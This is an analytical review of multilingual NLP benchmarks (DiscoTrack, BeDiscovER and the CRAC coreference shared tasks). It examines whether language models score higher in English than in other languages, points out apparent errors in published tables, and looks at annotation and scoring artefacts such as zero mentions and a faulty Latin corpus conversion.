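With examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scores about 1 to 5 points higher in English than in other languages on five tasks and 3.5 points lower on ENTMAX. Without examples, its lead in English grows to 12.9 points on ENTCOREF and 11.0 points on RELIMP, but it scores 2.6 points lower in English on RELCLF. The gap between English and other languages therefore depends heavily on the prompt, even with the same model and texts.

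On RELIMP, adding solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's English score by about 3 points and its average in other languages by 13. Its Chinese score rose from 12.6% to 39.8%. A model can't learn to read Chinese from a few examples, but it can learn which connectives the annotators preferred and how often they chose none. Most of the zero-shot gap between English and the other languages on this task therefore probably came from the model's unfamiliarity with the annotators' habits.

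On RELCLF, by contrast, adding examples to the prompt lowered GPT-5's score in all 12 languages, and its Russian score fell from 65.4% to 45.8%. GPT-5 may have favoured whichever of the 17 labels appeared in the examples. In the few-shot runs, it often confused "organization", the label for text that structures a document, with "conjunction" and "elaboration". Bu and colleagues suggest that longer prompts can distract smaller models, but this would not readily explain the drop for GPT-5, the strongest of the five models.

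### Scores by language

The next table shows GPT-5's few-shot scores in each language. A dash means that DiscoTrack has no questions for that task in that language.

| Language | ENTMAX | ENTCOUNT | ENTCOREF | RELCLF | RELEXP | RELIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 | 40.2 | 47.2 | 24.4 |
| German | 25.8 | 20.8 | 80.8 | 33.6 | 65.2 | 24.9 |
| Polish | 31.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 21.2 |
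| Turkish | 27.3 | 5.3 | 64.6 | 34.6 | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| Czech | 45.8 | 2.0 | 79.2 | 36.8 | 48.2 | – |
| Russian | 50.8 | 4.3 | 77.0 | 45.8 | – | 20.3 |
| French | 28.0 | 7.3 | 75.8 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Spanish | 45.4 | 4.0 | 52.2 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Chinese | – | – | – | 34.6 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Portuguese | – | – | – | 52.2 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Italian | – | – | – | 49.4 | 61.2 | – |
| Thai | – | – | – | 29.8 | 9.8 | – |

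GPT-5's scores are not consistently high or low in any language. German has the lowest score for naming the most-mentioned entity and the highest for finding connectives. Czech scores well above English on ENTMAX and far below it on ENTCOUNT, although both tasks require tracking the same entities in the same kind of text. If GPT-5 were simply worse at reading one language than another, it should score lower in that language on most tasks.

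GPT-5 names the most-mentioned entity more often in Spanish than in English, yet it does little better than chance on the Spanish yes/no coreference questions. The reason is unclear. Unspoken subjects might make these questions harder, since the questions mark mentions with curly brackets and a zero mention has no words to put between them. But the Czech and Polish corpora also contain many zero mentions, and GPT-5 answers about 80% of the questions on them correctly.

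On DiscoTrack's connective detection task, GPT-5 scores 65.2% in German and 9.8% in Thai, the widest gap between languages on any of the six tasks. A poor grasp of Thai probably doesn't explain the gap, since in BeDiscovER the smaller GPT-5-mini classifies Thai relations more accurately than those in any other language. DiscoTrack's task also requires the model to copy out the sentence and bracket exactly the words the annotators marked. Thai is normally written without spaces between words, but the corpus files list words separately. If the scorer compares individual words, it may reject some correct Thai answers. The models' raw answers would show whether it did.

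### Naming and counting entities

The reversed gap on ENTMAX comes from three languages. Without examples, GPT-5 scores 70.4% in Czech, 58.7% in Russian and 57.2% in Spanish, compared with 37.2% in English. It scores lower than in English in French, Polish, German and Turkish, between 22.7% and 32.2%.

Bu and colleagues offer the speech in the English texts as an explanation. Speech could plausibly make this task harder, because the main person in a conversation may appear mostly as "I" or "you", and the model has to find a proper name or description for that person. However, GPT-5 scores lower on the Turkish and German texts, which are all written, than on the English ones.

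Document length may matter as much. Documents in the main Czech and Spanish news corpora are on average only about a third as long as those in GUM, the mixed English corpus, and a short news article has fewer people and things that could be the most mentioned. German newspaper commentaries are shorter still, but an average one has only about 14 mentions in total of people and things that come up more than once. The most-mentioned one may have just three or four, so missing one pronoun could change the answer.

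GUM covers many genres, so researchers could test the speech explanation directly by comparing GPT-5's scores on English news and English conversations. If the two scores were the same, speech could not explain why GPT-5 scores lower on English than on Czech. Bu and colleagues do not break down the English score by genre.

A test with matching content gave a different result. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2026) introduces MLRBench, a set of long-document questions that are parallel across seven languages. One openly available model did much worse in languages with little training data, particularly when it had to combine several facts or recognise that the answer wasn't in the text. ENTMAX and ENTCOUNT also require a model to combine information from a whole document. The English disadvantage on ENTMAX may therefore disappear, or turn into an advantage, if the documents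 are the same in every language. This remains uncertain because MLRBench's questions aren't about coreference and the result comes from a different model.

Bu and colleagues write that scores outside English are often higher on ENTCOUNT too. For GPT-5, only the German score is higher, and the German questions seem unusually easy to guess. Given examples, mT0-XL, the weakest model overall, got less than 1% of the English questions right but 18.5% of the German ones, close to GPT-5's 20.8%. Entities in short German texts rarely have many mentions, so most of the correct answers are probably small numbers.

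Exact accuracy doesn't show how far off a wrong count is. Bu and colleagues therefore also report the root mean square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i - \text{true}_i)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, and large mistakes count more than small ones. If the correct answers are spread evenly from 1 to 20, as Bu and colleagues intended, a program that always answered "10" would have an error of about 5.8 and be right 5% of the time. GPT-5's few-shot error is 8.1 in English, 10.3 in Czech and 3.8 in German. Its error is higher than that program's in every language except German.

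On ENTCOUNT, GPT-5 is right only 2% of the time in Czech, worse than random guessing. Such a low score suggests a consistent mistake, likely counting only the repetitions of a name, because the prompt doesn't tell the model to include pronouns. Always answering "2" would give an error of about 10.3, the same as GPT-5's in Czech. ENTCOUNT may therefore mainly measure whether a model uses the intended counting rule.

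### The French coreference questions

Aya-Expanse's few-shot score of 93.8% in French probably came from giving the same answer almost every time. Its identical zero-shot score fits this explanation, as does mT0-XL's few-shot score of 6.0% in French, which is about what a model would get by always giving the other answer.

If so, one answer is correct for about 469 of the 500 French questions and the other for about 31. Without examples, GPT-5 answered 98 questions (19.6%) correctly. Its answers therefore differed from the answer key on at least 371 of the 469 questions with the common answer, or 79%. Random guessing would differ on about half. Either GPT-5 interpreted the question differently than intended, or the French answer key contains a systematic error.

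GPT-5's French score rose to 75.8% when the prompt included examples. The examples may have clarified the task, or merely shown which answer was more common. A program that always gave the more common answer would still score 18 points higher than GPT-5.

These questions account for much of the apparent English gap. Without French, GPT-5's zero-shot gap on ENTCOREF shrinks from 12.9 points to 6.3, while its few-shot gap rises only slightly, from 2.5 to 3.0.

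The German questions appear to be unbalanced in the other direction, since Aya-Expanse got only 21.2% of them right with examples. If it gave the same answer every time, always giving the opposite answer would get 82 of the 104 questions right. GPT-5's score of 80.8% with examples, or 84 questions right, would then be only two questions better.

A simple remedy would be to calculate accuracy separately for the "yes" questions and the "no" questions and average the two. A model that always gave the same answer would then score 50% in every language.

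### Errors in the per-language tables

Some of DiscoTrack's per-language scores are almost certainly wrong. The third version of Bu and colleagues' paper, from November 2025, still contains the problems below.

| Task | Problem | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RELCLF | The Italian and Thai scores are identical for four of the five models, both with and without examples | One language's scores replaced the other's |
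| RELCLF | The Chinese and Spanish scores are identical for three models, and Qwen's German and Polish scores are identical too | The same kind of copying error |
| ENTCOREF | Qwen's Turkish and Czech scores are identical | The same kind of copying error |
| RELEXP | Aya-Expanse's few-shot scores in Chinese and Italian equal GPT-4o mini's zero-shot scores | Figures from one model's row ended up in another's |
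| ENTMAX | One column has the heading "Dutch", but DiscoTrack has no Dutch questions | The column contains the Polish scores |
| RELIMP | GPT-5's Portuguese scores and GPT-4o mini's Chinese scores don't match any whole number of correct answers | The calculation used the wrong set of questions or the wrong total |

Some RELIMP scores don't match the number of questions in the language they are reported for. GPT-5 scores 12.58% in Portuguese, but no number of correct answers to the 316 Portuguese questions gives that percentage. It does fit 41 correct answers out of 326, which is the number of Polish questions. GPT-5's other Portuguese score, 1.84%, also fits a total of 326. GPT-4o mini's Chinese scores fit a total of 296, the number of Russian questions, but not 500, the number of Chinese questions.

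Without examples, GPT-4o mini scores between 33% and 54% on RELCLF in English, German, Polish, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. In Czech, Chinese, Italian, Thai, French and Spanish, it scores between 6% and 11%, not far above chance. These scores are doubtful, because it is hard to believe that a model could classify relations in Turkish but not in French, and GPT-5 shows no such split.

BeDiscovER gives further reason for doubt, because it uses the same labels and much of the same data. Li and Carenini found that GPT-4o mini scored 30.1% in Czech, 25.3% in Chinese, 27.1% in Italian, 43.7% in Thai and 28.8% in French. Only its Spanish score, 9.8%, was nearly as low as in DiscoTrack. The difference in prompts is unlikely to explain why the model does so much worse in DiscoTrack in those five languages but better in most of the others.

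GPT-4o mini's apparent advantage in English depends on these doubtful scores. Its zero-shot average is 33.4% in English and 24.9% across all 11 other languages. Without the six languages in the low group, the average for the other languages rises to 43.9%, which is 10.5 points above English. GPT-5's RELCLF scores show none of the duplication between languages and are probably more reliable.

### BeDiscovER's relation scores in 16 languages

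Li and Carenini tested mainly reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These included GPT-5-mini at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and several sizes of Qwen3. For comparison, they tested GPT-4o mini, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen2.5-72B, which have no special training in reasoning. They ran each experiment three times and gave the models no solved examples.

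The table orders the languages by the number of relations in DISRPT's training data. GPT-5-mini's scores are from its higher effort level. DeDisCo, the best relation classifier in the DISRPT 2025 competition, is the only trained system shown.

| Language | Training relations | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | DeDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 133,731 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 78.4 |
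| Chinese | 22,000 | 25.3 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 78.6 |
| Russian | 20,014 | 18.3 | 38.4 | 45.1 | 73.9 |
| Portuguese | 12,942 | 33.6 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 75.9 |
| Thai | 8,274 | 43.7 | 61.1 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 7,834 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 36.9 | 59.9 |
| Polish | 7,040 | 28.6 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| Persian | 4,100 | 17.4 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 59.3 |
| German | 4,072 | 22.4 | 38.1 | 44.3 | 65.5 |
| Spanish | 2,679 | 9.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 72.3 |
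| Basque | 2,533 | 23.6 | 38.4 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| Turkish | 2,444 | 29.9 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 64.0 |
| French | 2,177 | 28.8 | 43.5 | 44.3 | 60.1 |
| Dutch | 1,608 | 22.6 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 67.4 |
| Czech | 978 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| Italian | 944 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 72.0 |

GPT-5-mini scores 47.1% in English and an average of 45.5% in the other 15 languages, a gap of 1.6 points. The gap is between 0.3 and 3.8 points for all ten models and settings with published scores by language. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its English score by 3.4 points and its average in the other languages by 4.7.

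Li and Carenini report that the reasoning models score about 20 points below the trained systems on average. The difference between GPT-5-mini and DeDisCo ranges from about 8 points in Basque to 33 in Chinese. It is also among the largest in English, the language with the most training data, at 31 points. DeDisCo's gap between English and other languages is about 10 points, much larger than that of any prompted model.

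### What the flat scores show

Li and Carenini describe the prompted models' scores as nearly flat across languages, meaning that scores hardly rise with the amount of DISRPT training data. The linear correlation is between 0.2 and 0.3 and isn't statistically significant. Scores still vary between languages, and GPT-5-mini gets 33.0% in Persian and 64.9% in Thai.

With only 16 languages, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. A measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be anything from slightly negative to strongly positive.

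The amount of DISRPT data is also the wrong measure for many purposes. It matters for DeDisCo, which was trained on that data, but Li and Carenini gave the prompted models no examples from it. It also doesn't show how much text in each language the models were originally trained on. Nigerian Pidgin has more than three times as many DISRPT relations as French, but there is far more French text online. A flat line on this scale therefore doesn't show that a model performs as well in languages with little online text as in those with a lot.

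The similar scores across languages are evidence against a large English advantage on this task. If prompted models could classify relations well only in English, English would score highest, but GPT-5-mini scores higher in Thai, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The scores are weaker evidence about any particular language, because each score also depends on the corpora used. For example, the high Polish score could come from the ISO framework, which only the Polish data follow, rather than from the language.

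Differences within English are even larger than those between languages. GPT-5-mini scores 63.6% on the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) but 25.1% on the Enhanced RST version of GENTLE, a small English corpus of unusual kinds of text. It scores 47.7% on the PDTB version of GENTLE, which contains the same texts. The choice of framework matters less on GUM, whose two versions give 50.8% and 47.4%.

Low scores can also hide differences in comprehension. Suppose a model understands a share *u* of the passages in a language. When it understands one, it chooses the annotators' label with probability *a*, and otherwise it guesses among the 17 labels:

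$$\text{score} = u \times a + (1-u) \times \frac{1}{17}$$

If the model understands 95% of English passages and 80% of Basque ones, and *a* is 50% in both languages, it scores 47.8% in English and 41.2% in Basque. A 15-point gap in comprehension therefore produces a gap of less than 7 points in the score. These figures are invented, but the scores are close to GPT-5-mini's 47.1% and 42.5%. When scores are low, a small gap between languages can reflect a larger gap in understanding.

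Li and Carenini conclude from the low scores that language models can generalise across languages to some extent but lack robust internal representations of discourse relations. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their prompts list the 17 labels without defining them, so a model can understand how two statements are connected and still choose the wrong label. Trained systems can learn the annotators' labelling habits from thousands of examples. The gap in scores between prompted models and trained systems reflects both comprehension and knowledge of those habits, and the experiment can't separate the two.

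### Contamination

Bu and colleagues argue that contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, had little effect. As examples of new data, they cite the bridging corpus GUMBridge and the new datasets and labels in DISRPT 2025. But GUMBridge supplies only English tasks, so it can't rule out contamination in other languages. New labels on older corpora also offer little protection, since a model that had learned the original label "contingency.cause.reason" would have little trouble with the new label "causal".

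The models' modest scores, the other part of the argument, are better evidence, because a model that could reproduce the original annotations should score much higher than 40% on English relations. But a low score doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since a model might know a news story well enough to work out who "he" is without having seen any coreference annotations.

Li and Carenini are more cautious, acknowledging that nobody outside the companies can tell what commercial models were trained on, so they can't be sure whether a good score reflects reasoning or memory. They included several recent datasets to reduce the risk of memorization and released their testing software so others can add more. Most of the recent datasets are in English, and only the DISRPT collection helps reduce that risk in other languages.

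Contamination could distort the gap between English and other languages as well as the scores themselves. If English corpora are more widely copied online, models may have been trained on more of the English answers, which would make the gap look too large. GPT-5-mini scored 63.6% on the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), one of the best-known corpora in the field, and 47.4% on the PDTB version of GUM. Contamination would explain this difference, but so would the simpler possibility that newspaper articles are easier than GUM's mixture of speech and writing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need new texts in several languages, written after the models' training ended and annotated under the same rules.

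### The age of the models

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both released in 2025, are the newest OpenAI models in the two studies. Developers have since released stronger models, and neither study includes one from 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, especially on tasks where extra reasoning helped. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily score higher on every task, though. Even one that reads French perfectly would get a low score on French coreference if the answer key is wrong.

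## Trained coreference systems across languages

A trained system can learn the annotators' rules, so its scores should depend less on luck than a prompted model's. The CRAC shared task, a yearly competition in coreference resolution, has tested such systems on the CorefUD corpora since 2022. Its 2026 winner scored higher in Russian than on any of the three English corpora. Scores were higher in English than in most other languages, but many of the differences come from omitted pronouns, annotation rules and, in one case, a faulty file.

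### The task and its score

Each team receives documents without coreference annotation. Its system has to find the mentions, add the zero mentions and group them all by what they refer to. Systems that rely mainly on generative language models compete in one track and all other systems in another, and both tracks use the same texts.

The organisers rank systems by CoNLL F1, the average of three F1 scores that compare the system's groups with the annotators':

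- MUC counts links. A group of three mentions needs two links to hold it together, and MUC measures how many of these links the system got right.
- B-cubed takes each mention in turn and measures how far the system's group for it overlaps with the true group.
- CEAF-e pairs each true entity with at most one of the system's groups and measures how well the pairs match.

The text about Anna and the locksmith has five mentions of people: three of Anna and two of the locksmith. Suppose a system puts all five in one group. For each mention of Anna, three of the five mentions in the group are right, and for each mention of the locksmith, two are. B-cubed precision is the average over the five mentions:

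$$\text{precision} = \frac{3 \times \frac{3}{5} + 2 \times \frac{2}{5}}{5} = 0.52$$

Recall is 1 because the group contains everything that belongs with each mention, so F1 is 68.4%. The table compares this mistake with a milder one.

| Mistake | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF-e | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts Anna and the locksmith in one group | 85.7 | 68.4 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| Misses the last "Anna" | 80.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |

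MUC alone would rank the first system higher, even though that system doesn't distinguish the two people. Averaging the three measures corrects this, but the resulting CoNLL F1 is hard to interpret, since a score of 68% doesn't mean that a system resolved 68% of the references correctly.

A predicted mention counts as found if it has the same head word as the annotators' mention. The first competition used a slightly stricter rule that also rejected mentions with extra words but didn't penalise missing ones. Žabokrtský, Konopík and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report that several entries, including the winner, exploited this rule by cutting every mention down to one word. The main score excluded things mentioned only once, because most of the corpora at the time didn't mark them.

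Zero mentions have no head word to compare, so the scorer pairs the system's zero mentions with the annotators' within each sentence by the verb they depend on and their grammatical role. For example, a system that adds an unspoken "she" as the subject of *llamó* ("called") gets credit wherever it places the extra word in the sentence.

The final score is the unweighted average over all datasets, so a Latin corpus of 26,000 words counts as much as a Czech one of 1.2 million. In *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) call this the fairest method because they want systems that perform consistently on every dataset. Averaging the systems' ranks instead would have given first place in that year's language model track to a different system, which scored zero on Ancient Hebrew.

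### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 competition covered 22 datasets in 17 languages. CorPipe, a system from Charles University in Prague, won with a score of 75.84. The best language model entry, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored 62.96, almost 13 points lower. The 2026 competition covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. CorPipe won again with 77.11, but the best language model was less than 3 points behind at 74.32.

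CorPipe is built on an encoder, a model that turns text into numerical representations and doesn't generate text. A separate model first predicts the zero mentions. CorPipe then processes each sentence with its surrounding context, marks the mentions and links each one to its most likely earlier mention. A mention that links to itself starts a new entity. The winning entry combines seven such models. In *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*, Straka (2026) trained each model on all the datasets together, without labels identifying each text's language or corpus.

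LatticeNLP, the best language model entry, uses the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It copies out the text six sentences at a time and adds a numbered tag after the head word of each mention. The team trained it on all the datasets together and then made a separate version for each dataset. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* reports that tagging only the head word was the most useful format change in the team's trials with a smaller model, adding about 3 points. The format suits the official scoring rule, which does not require complete mentions. If it did, LatticeNLP would score 41.8 and CorPipe 74.1, so LatticeNLP has nearly caught up with CorPipe only on the simpler version of the task.

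The third system in the table below is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which its team prompted but did not fine-tune. The prompt contained detailed annotation advice and, for nearly every corpus, three examples of up to 500 words. The system averaged 46.19, compared with 54.54 for the organisers' baseline, a much older type of system that they retrain every year.

The table lists the datasets in order of CorPipe's score. An asterisk marks those that test zero mentions.

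| Dataset | CorPipe | LatticeNLP | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian RuCor | 86.2 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 68.2 |
| **English LitBank** | 85.3 | 85.4 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| Spanish AnCora* | 85.3 | 78.3 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| Catalan AnCora* | 84.4 | 77.0 | 41.3 | 67.9 |
| French LitBankFr | 82.5 | 80.2 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Polish PCC* | 82.1 | 78.3 | 43.2 | 67.5 |
| Czech PDT* | 81.8 | 76.3 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
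| **English FantasyCoref** | 81.1 | 78.8 | 58.1 | 65.1 |
| Czech PCEDT* | 79.3 | 72.8 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Ancient Greek PROIEL* | 79.0 | 74.9 | 43.4 | 30.6 |
| Norwegian Bokmål NARC | 78.9 | 81.2 | 54.5 | 61.4 |
| Hindi HDTB | 78.4 | 76.8 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| **English GUM** | 77.4 | 76.9 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk NARC | 76.8 | 77.6 | 53.5 | 61.1 |
| Czech PDTSC* | 76.7 | 70.9 | 40.9 | 66.1 |
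| French ANCOR | 76.5 | 77.3 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Lithuanian LCC | 76.1 | 65.3 | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| German PotsdamCC | 75.0 | 71.3 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | 74.7 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Ancient Hebrew PTNK | 74.5 | 79.8 | 61.4 | 31.7 |
| Turkish ITCC* | 73.5 | 73.1 | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| French Democrat | 73.4 | 74.5 | 20.7 | 55.6 |
| Hungarian SzegedKoref* | 72.6 | 66.6 | 37.3 | 54.3 |
| Korean ECMT | 70.3 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 65.0 |
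| Old Church Slavonic PROIEL* | 68.8 | 60.1 | 29.4 | 24.7 |
| Hungarian KorKor* | 68.7 | 65.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Latin CorefLat | 62.6 | 58.7 | 32.8 | 6.8 |

### English and the other languages

CorPipe's English scores range from 77.4 to 85.3. Nine datasets in other languages fall within that range, one is above it and 14 are below. English GUM ranks 13th, behind Ancient Greek, which has far less training text. CorPipe therefore does fairly well in English, but whether Polish looks easier or harder than English depends on the English corpus used.

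Claude Haiku 4.5 has a much clearer advantage in English. Its English scores rank first, fifth and sixth among the 27 datasets and average about 14 points higher than its scores on the others. Zero mentions probably explain part of the gap. Haiku scores at most 47.3 on the 11 datasets that test them, but between 46 and 61 on 10 of the 13 other non-English datasets. CorPipe's scores show no such division, and its results on Spanish and Catalan, which include zero mentions, are among its best.

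Haiku also misses many mentions, a problem that isn't specific to any language. According to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, it found on average only 54% of the mentions that the annotators had marked, compared with 87% for CorPipe, and a system can't group mentions it hasn't found. Three examples may be too few to show which words a corpus's annotators count as mentions. Haiku fell below the baseline on all three English datasets too.

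The French results support this explanation. LitBankFr consists mainly of passages from novels that are also in Democrat, but its annotators marked only some kinds of entity, while Democrat's marked nearly everything. Haiku scored 46.7 on LitBankFr and 20.7 on Democrat. This 26-point difference, in one language and on similar texts, is almost twice Haiku's average English advantage.

How a system handles long documents can also look like a language effect. The University of West Bohemia also fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and its entry scored 73.83 overall, almost matching LatticeNLP. On LitBankFr, however, it scored 60.5 against LatticeNLP's 80.2. The team had processed this corpus and three others through a moving window to reduce computation. The entry scored 77.5 on French conversations, slightly above LatticeNLP, so a general weakness in French is unlikely.

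Prompted models do not always do best in English. In a 2025 entry, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 61.74 with a few examples in the prompt, well above that year's baseline of 56.01. It scored 69.8 and 70.4 on the two English datasets and did better on six others: Polish, Hindi, Russian, Norwegian Bokmål, French conversations and Ancient Hebrew. Another prompted entry also beat the baseline on average, but it is weak evidence about prompting. Its scores on 12 of the 22 datasets are identical to the baseline's, presumably because it reused the baseline's output.

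The 2026 organisers conclude from Haiku's result that prompting alone wasn't enough to beat the baseline. Gemini's result the year before suggests that this depends on the model and the prompt. The two entries were also tested on different sets of corpora, so their averages aren't directly comparable. Neither model is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

Gemini scored 80.2 on Ancient Hebrew, by far its best result on any dataset and about 10 points above CorPipe. LatticeNLP also beat CorPipe there in 2026. Novák and colleagues couldn't explain Gemini's result, though they noticed that it marked almost exactly as many mentions as the annotators had. The corpus comes from the Hebrew Bible, so the models may have learned the stories, or even who "he" is in a given verse, from the many translations online. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini scored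 only about 58 on each of the Ancient Greek and Old Church Slavonic corpora, which come from a project on Bible translations.

### Zero mentions

A system could ignore zero mentions without lowering its English score. GUM is the only English corpus in the competition with empty nodes, the extra lines that stand for unspoken words, and none of the empty nodes in its test set refers back to an earlier mention.

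Elsewhere, Straka measured how much performance drops when a system ignores empty nodes. The table shows results for the largest version of CorPipe on the development data with no empty nodes, with those predicted by the separate model, and with those marked by annotators.

| Corpus | Empty nodes per 1,000 words | No empty nodes | Predicted | Annotators' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan AnCora | 15 | 77.3 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
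| Spanish AnCora | 18 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| Czech PDT | 25 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Czech PCEDT | 31 | 69.6 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Polish PCC | 35 | 69.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Hungarian SzegedKoref | 39 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| Hungarian KorKor | 64 | 52.2 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Czech PDTSC | 84 | 58.2 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| Ancient Greek PROIEL | 98 | 60.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| Old Church Slavonic PROIEL | 102 | 53.3 | 65.6 | 71.8 |
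| Turkish ITCC | 209 | 34.5 | 65.7 | 80.3 |

Leaving out empty nodes lowers scores by almost 13 points on average and by 31 points in Turkish. The loss generally grows with the number of unspoken words. When the model is given the annotators' own empty nodes, which mark where pronouns are missing, its Turkish score rises to 80.3, closing the gap with English GUM, where the same model scores 79.2.

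The rest of the task may not be as easy in Turkish. Annotators tend to add empty nodes where they refer to something, so the presence of a node gives away part of the answer. The first competition had the same flaw because the organisers left the empty nodes in the test texts, a set-up that Žabokrtský and colleagues called slightly unrealistic.

The organisers also score zero mentions separately. A zero mention counts as correct if the system groups it with at least one earlier mention of the right person or thing. In 2022, the best systems had F1 scores above 90% on most of the corpora. Since 2024, the test has been harder because systems have had to find the zero mentions themselves, and scores have been lower. On Czech PCEDT, a corpus of news translated from English, the winner's score fell from 87% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, and was back up to 74% in 2026. Because the test changed, the drop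 in 2024 doesn't show that systems had become much worse at Czech.

The 2026 scores still differ widely between corpora. CorPipe scored 93% in Spanish, 90% in Polish and 86% in Turkish, but only 74% on Czech PCEDT. The organisers say that dropped pronouns are linguistically no more complex in Czech than in Hungarian or Turkish, and they attribute the low score to the Czech annotation guidelines. Results from the model that predicts empty nodes partly support this view. On the development texts, its F1 for attaching empty nodes to the right word was 91% in Polish and 71% on Czech PCEDT, although the two languages are closely related and drop pronouns in similar ways.

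When the organisers gave their old baseline the annotators' empty nodes, it resolved zero mentions better than every competing system on all three Czech corpora. On PCEDT it scored 78%, against CorPipe's 74%. The stronger systems apparently have more trouble predicting where Czech annotators add an empty node than working out whom it refers to.

Haiku's zero-mention scores are far lower, at 47% in Turkish, 7% in Polish, 5% in Spanish and 0% in Catalan, where it added no empty nodes. According to the organisers' description, the entry doesn't predict empty nodes, although its output contains some. Its low scores thus partly reflect a design choice, and they don't show that Haiku fails to understand who is acting when a Spanish sentence has no subject pronoun.

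The fine-tuned language models handle zero mentions much better, and LatticeNLP scores 8 points higher than CorPipe on zero mentions in Hungarian KorKor. But LatticeNLP's overall score is lower than CorPipe's on all 11 datasets with zero mentions, by about 5 points on average. On the other 16 datasets, it averages only about 1 point lower than CorPipe and scores higher on seven of them.

### Learning the language and learning the rules

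A low score in a language could mean that a system lacks knowledge of the language or that it hasn't learned how annotators label coreference in that language. Straka tested how much systems depend on training data in the test language by removing all the corpora in one language, training on the rest and testing on the missing language. Scores fell by about 18 points on average.

The drop was much smaller for Catalan and Spanish, about 3 to 5 points. This could be because the languages are closely related or because their AnCora corpora come from the same project. The French results separate these explanations better. Removing French from the training data lowered scores by about 10 points on one French corpus, 20 on another and 30 on the third. Because the same language was removed each time, Straka suspects that much of the difference comes from the annotation scheme.

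Even in English, one version of CorPipe scored lower when Straka removed the English corpora from its training data, falling from 77.5 to 61.3 on GUM and from 79.8 to 61.9 on LitBank. This is probably because the system had not learned what the annotators of these corpora count as a mention. A lack of English can hardly be the reason, since its encoder had already learned from a great deal of English text.

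The LatticeNLP team found the same problem when it trained a small version of its model on all the datasets together. The model marked 28% too few mentions on French Democrat and 64% too many on LitBankFr, because it had learned a compromise between the two datasets' rules for marking mentions. Further training on each dataset separately raised the average score by about 8 points and the Ancient Hebrew score by 35.

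Most of this gain came from the extra training itself. A similar amount of additional training on all the datasets together raised the average from 54.4 to 60.2, about 1 point below the average with separate training. But this comparison covers only the average, and separate training may matter more for small corpora with unusual rules, whose examples make up a tiny part of the shared training data.

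### The Latin error

The new Latin corpus, CorefLat, produced the lowest score in the 2026 competition. The baseline scored 6.8 on it, compared with 24.7 on Old Church Slavonic, its next worst dataset, and 61.9 on English GUM. Plausible explanations include the corpus's small size, Latin's free word order, and the range of texts, from a comedy by Plautus, written in the second century BCE, to Augustine's *Confessions*, written about six centuries later.

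After the competition, the organisers found a mistake in their conversion program. CorefLat's annotators had recorded coreference in two ways, by linking one mention to another or by listing all the members of a group. The program copied the links but ignored the groups. Systems were therefore trained on incomplete annotations, and the scorer could penalise them for predicting coreference that the annotators had marked.

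The organisers extended the program to read both kinds of annotation and ran the baseline again. In this preliminary test, the baseline's score on Latin rose from 6.8 to about 37. More than half of the 55-point gap between Latin and English GUM had come from how the data was annotated. The remaining 25 points may reflect real difficulties with Latin, the small amount of training data or the mixture of periods and genres.

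In CorefLat's published statistics, only 5% of entities have first and last mentions more than 82 words apart, although the average document has over 1,600 words. The corresponding distance in English LitBank, which also consists of literature, is 1,939 words. CorefLat's short distance was a warning sign because one of its four texts is Caesar's account of the Gallic War, which would be hard to follow if nearly everyone in it were mentioned for only a few sentences.

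The error didn't affect all systems equally. CorPipe scored 62.6 on the same faulty data, probably because it learned from the training texts which connections the key left out. The organisers expect the corrected corpus to raise the other systems' scores too, but they have published a new result only for the baseline. Until they test CorPipe again, its Latin score isn't reliable evidence of how well it handles the language.

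A similar repair had already raised scores in Hungarian. Before the 2025 competition, the organisers largely rewrote the conversion of the KorKor corpus and corrected how it recorded unspoken words. The baseline's zero-mention score then rose by 10 points and the winner's by 8, which Novák and colleagues attribute to the repair.

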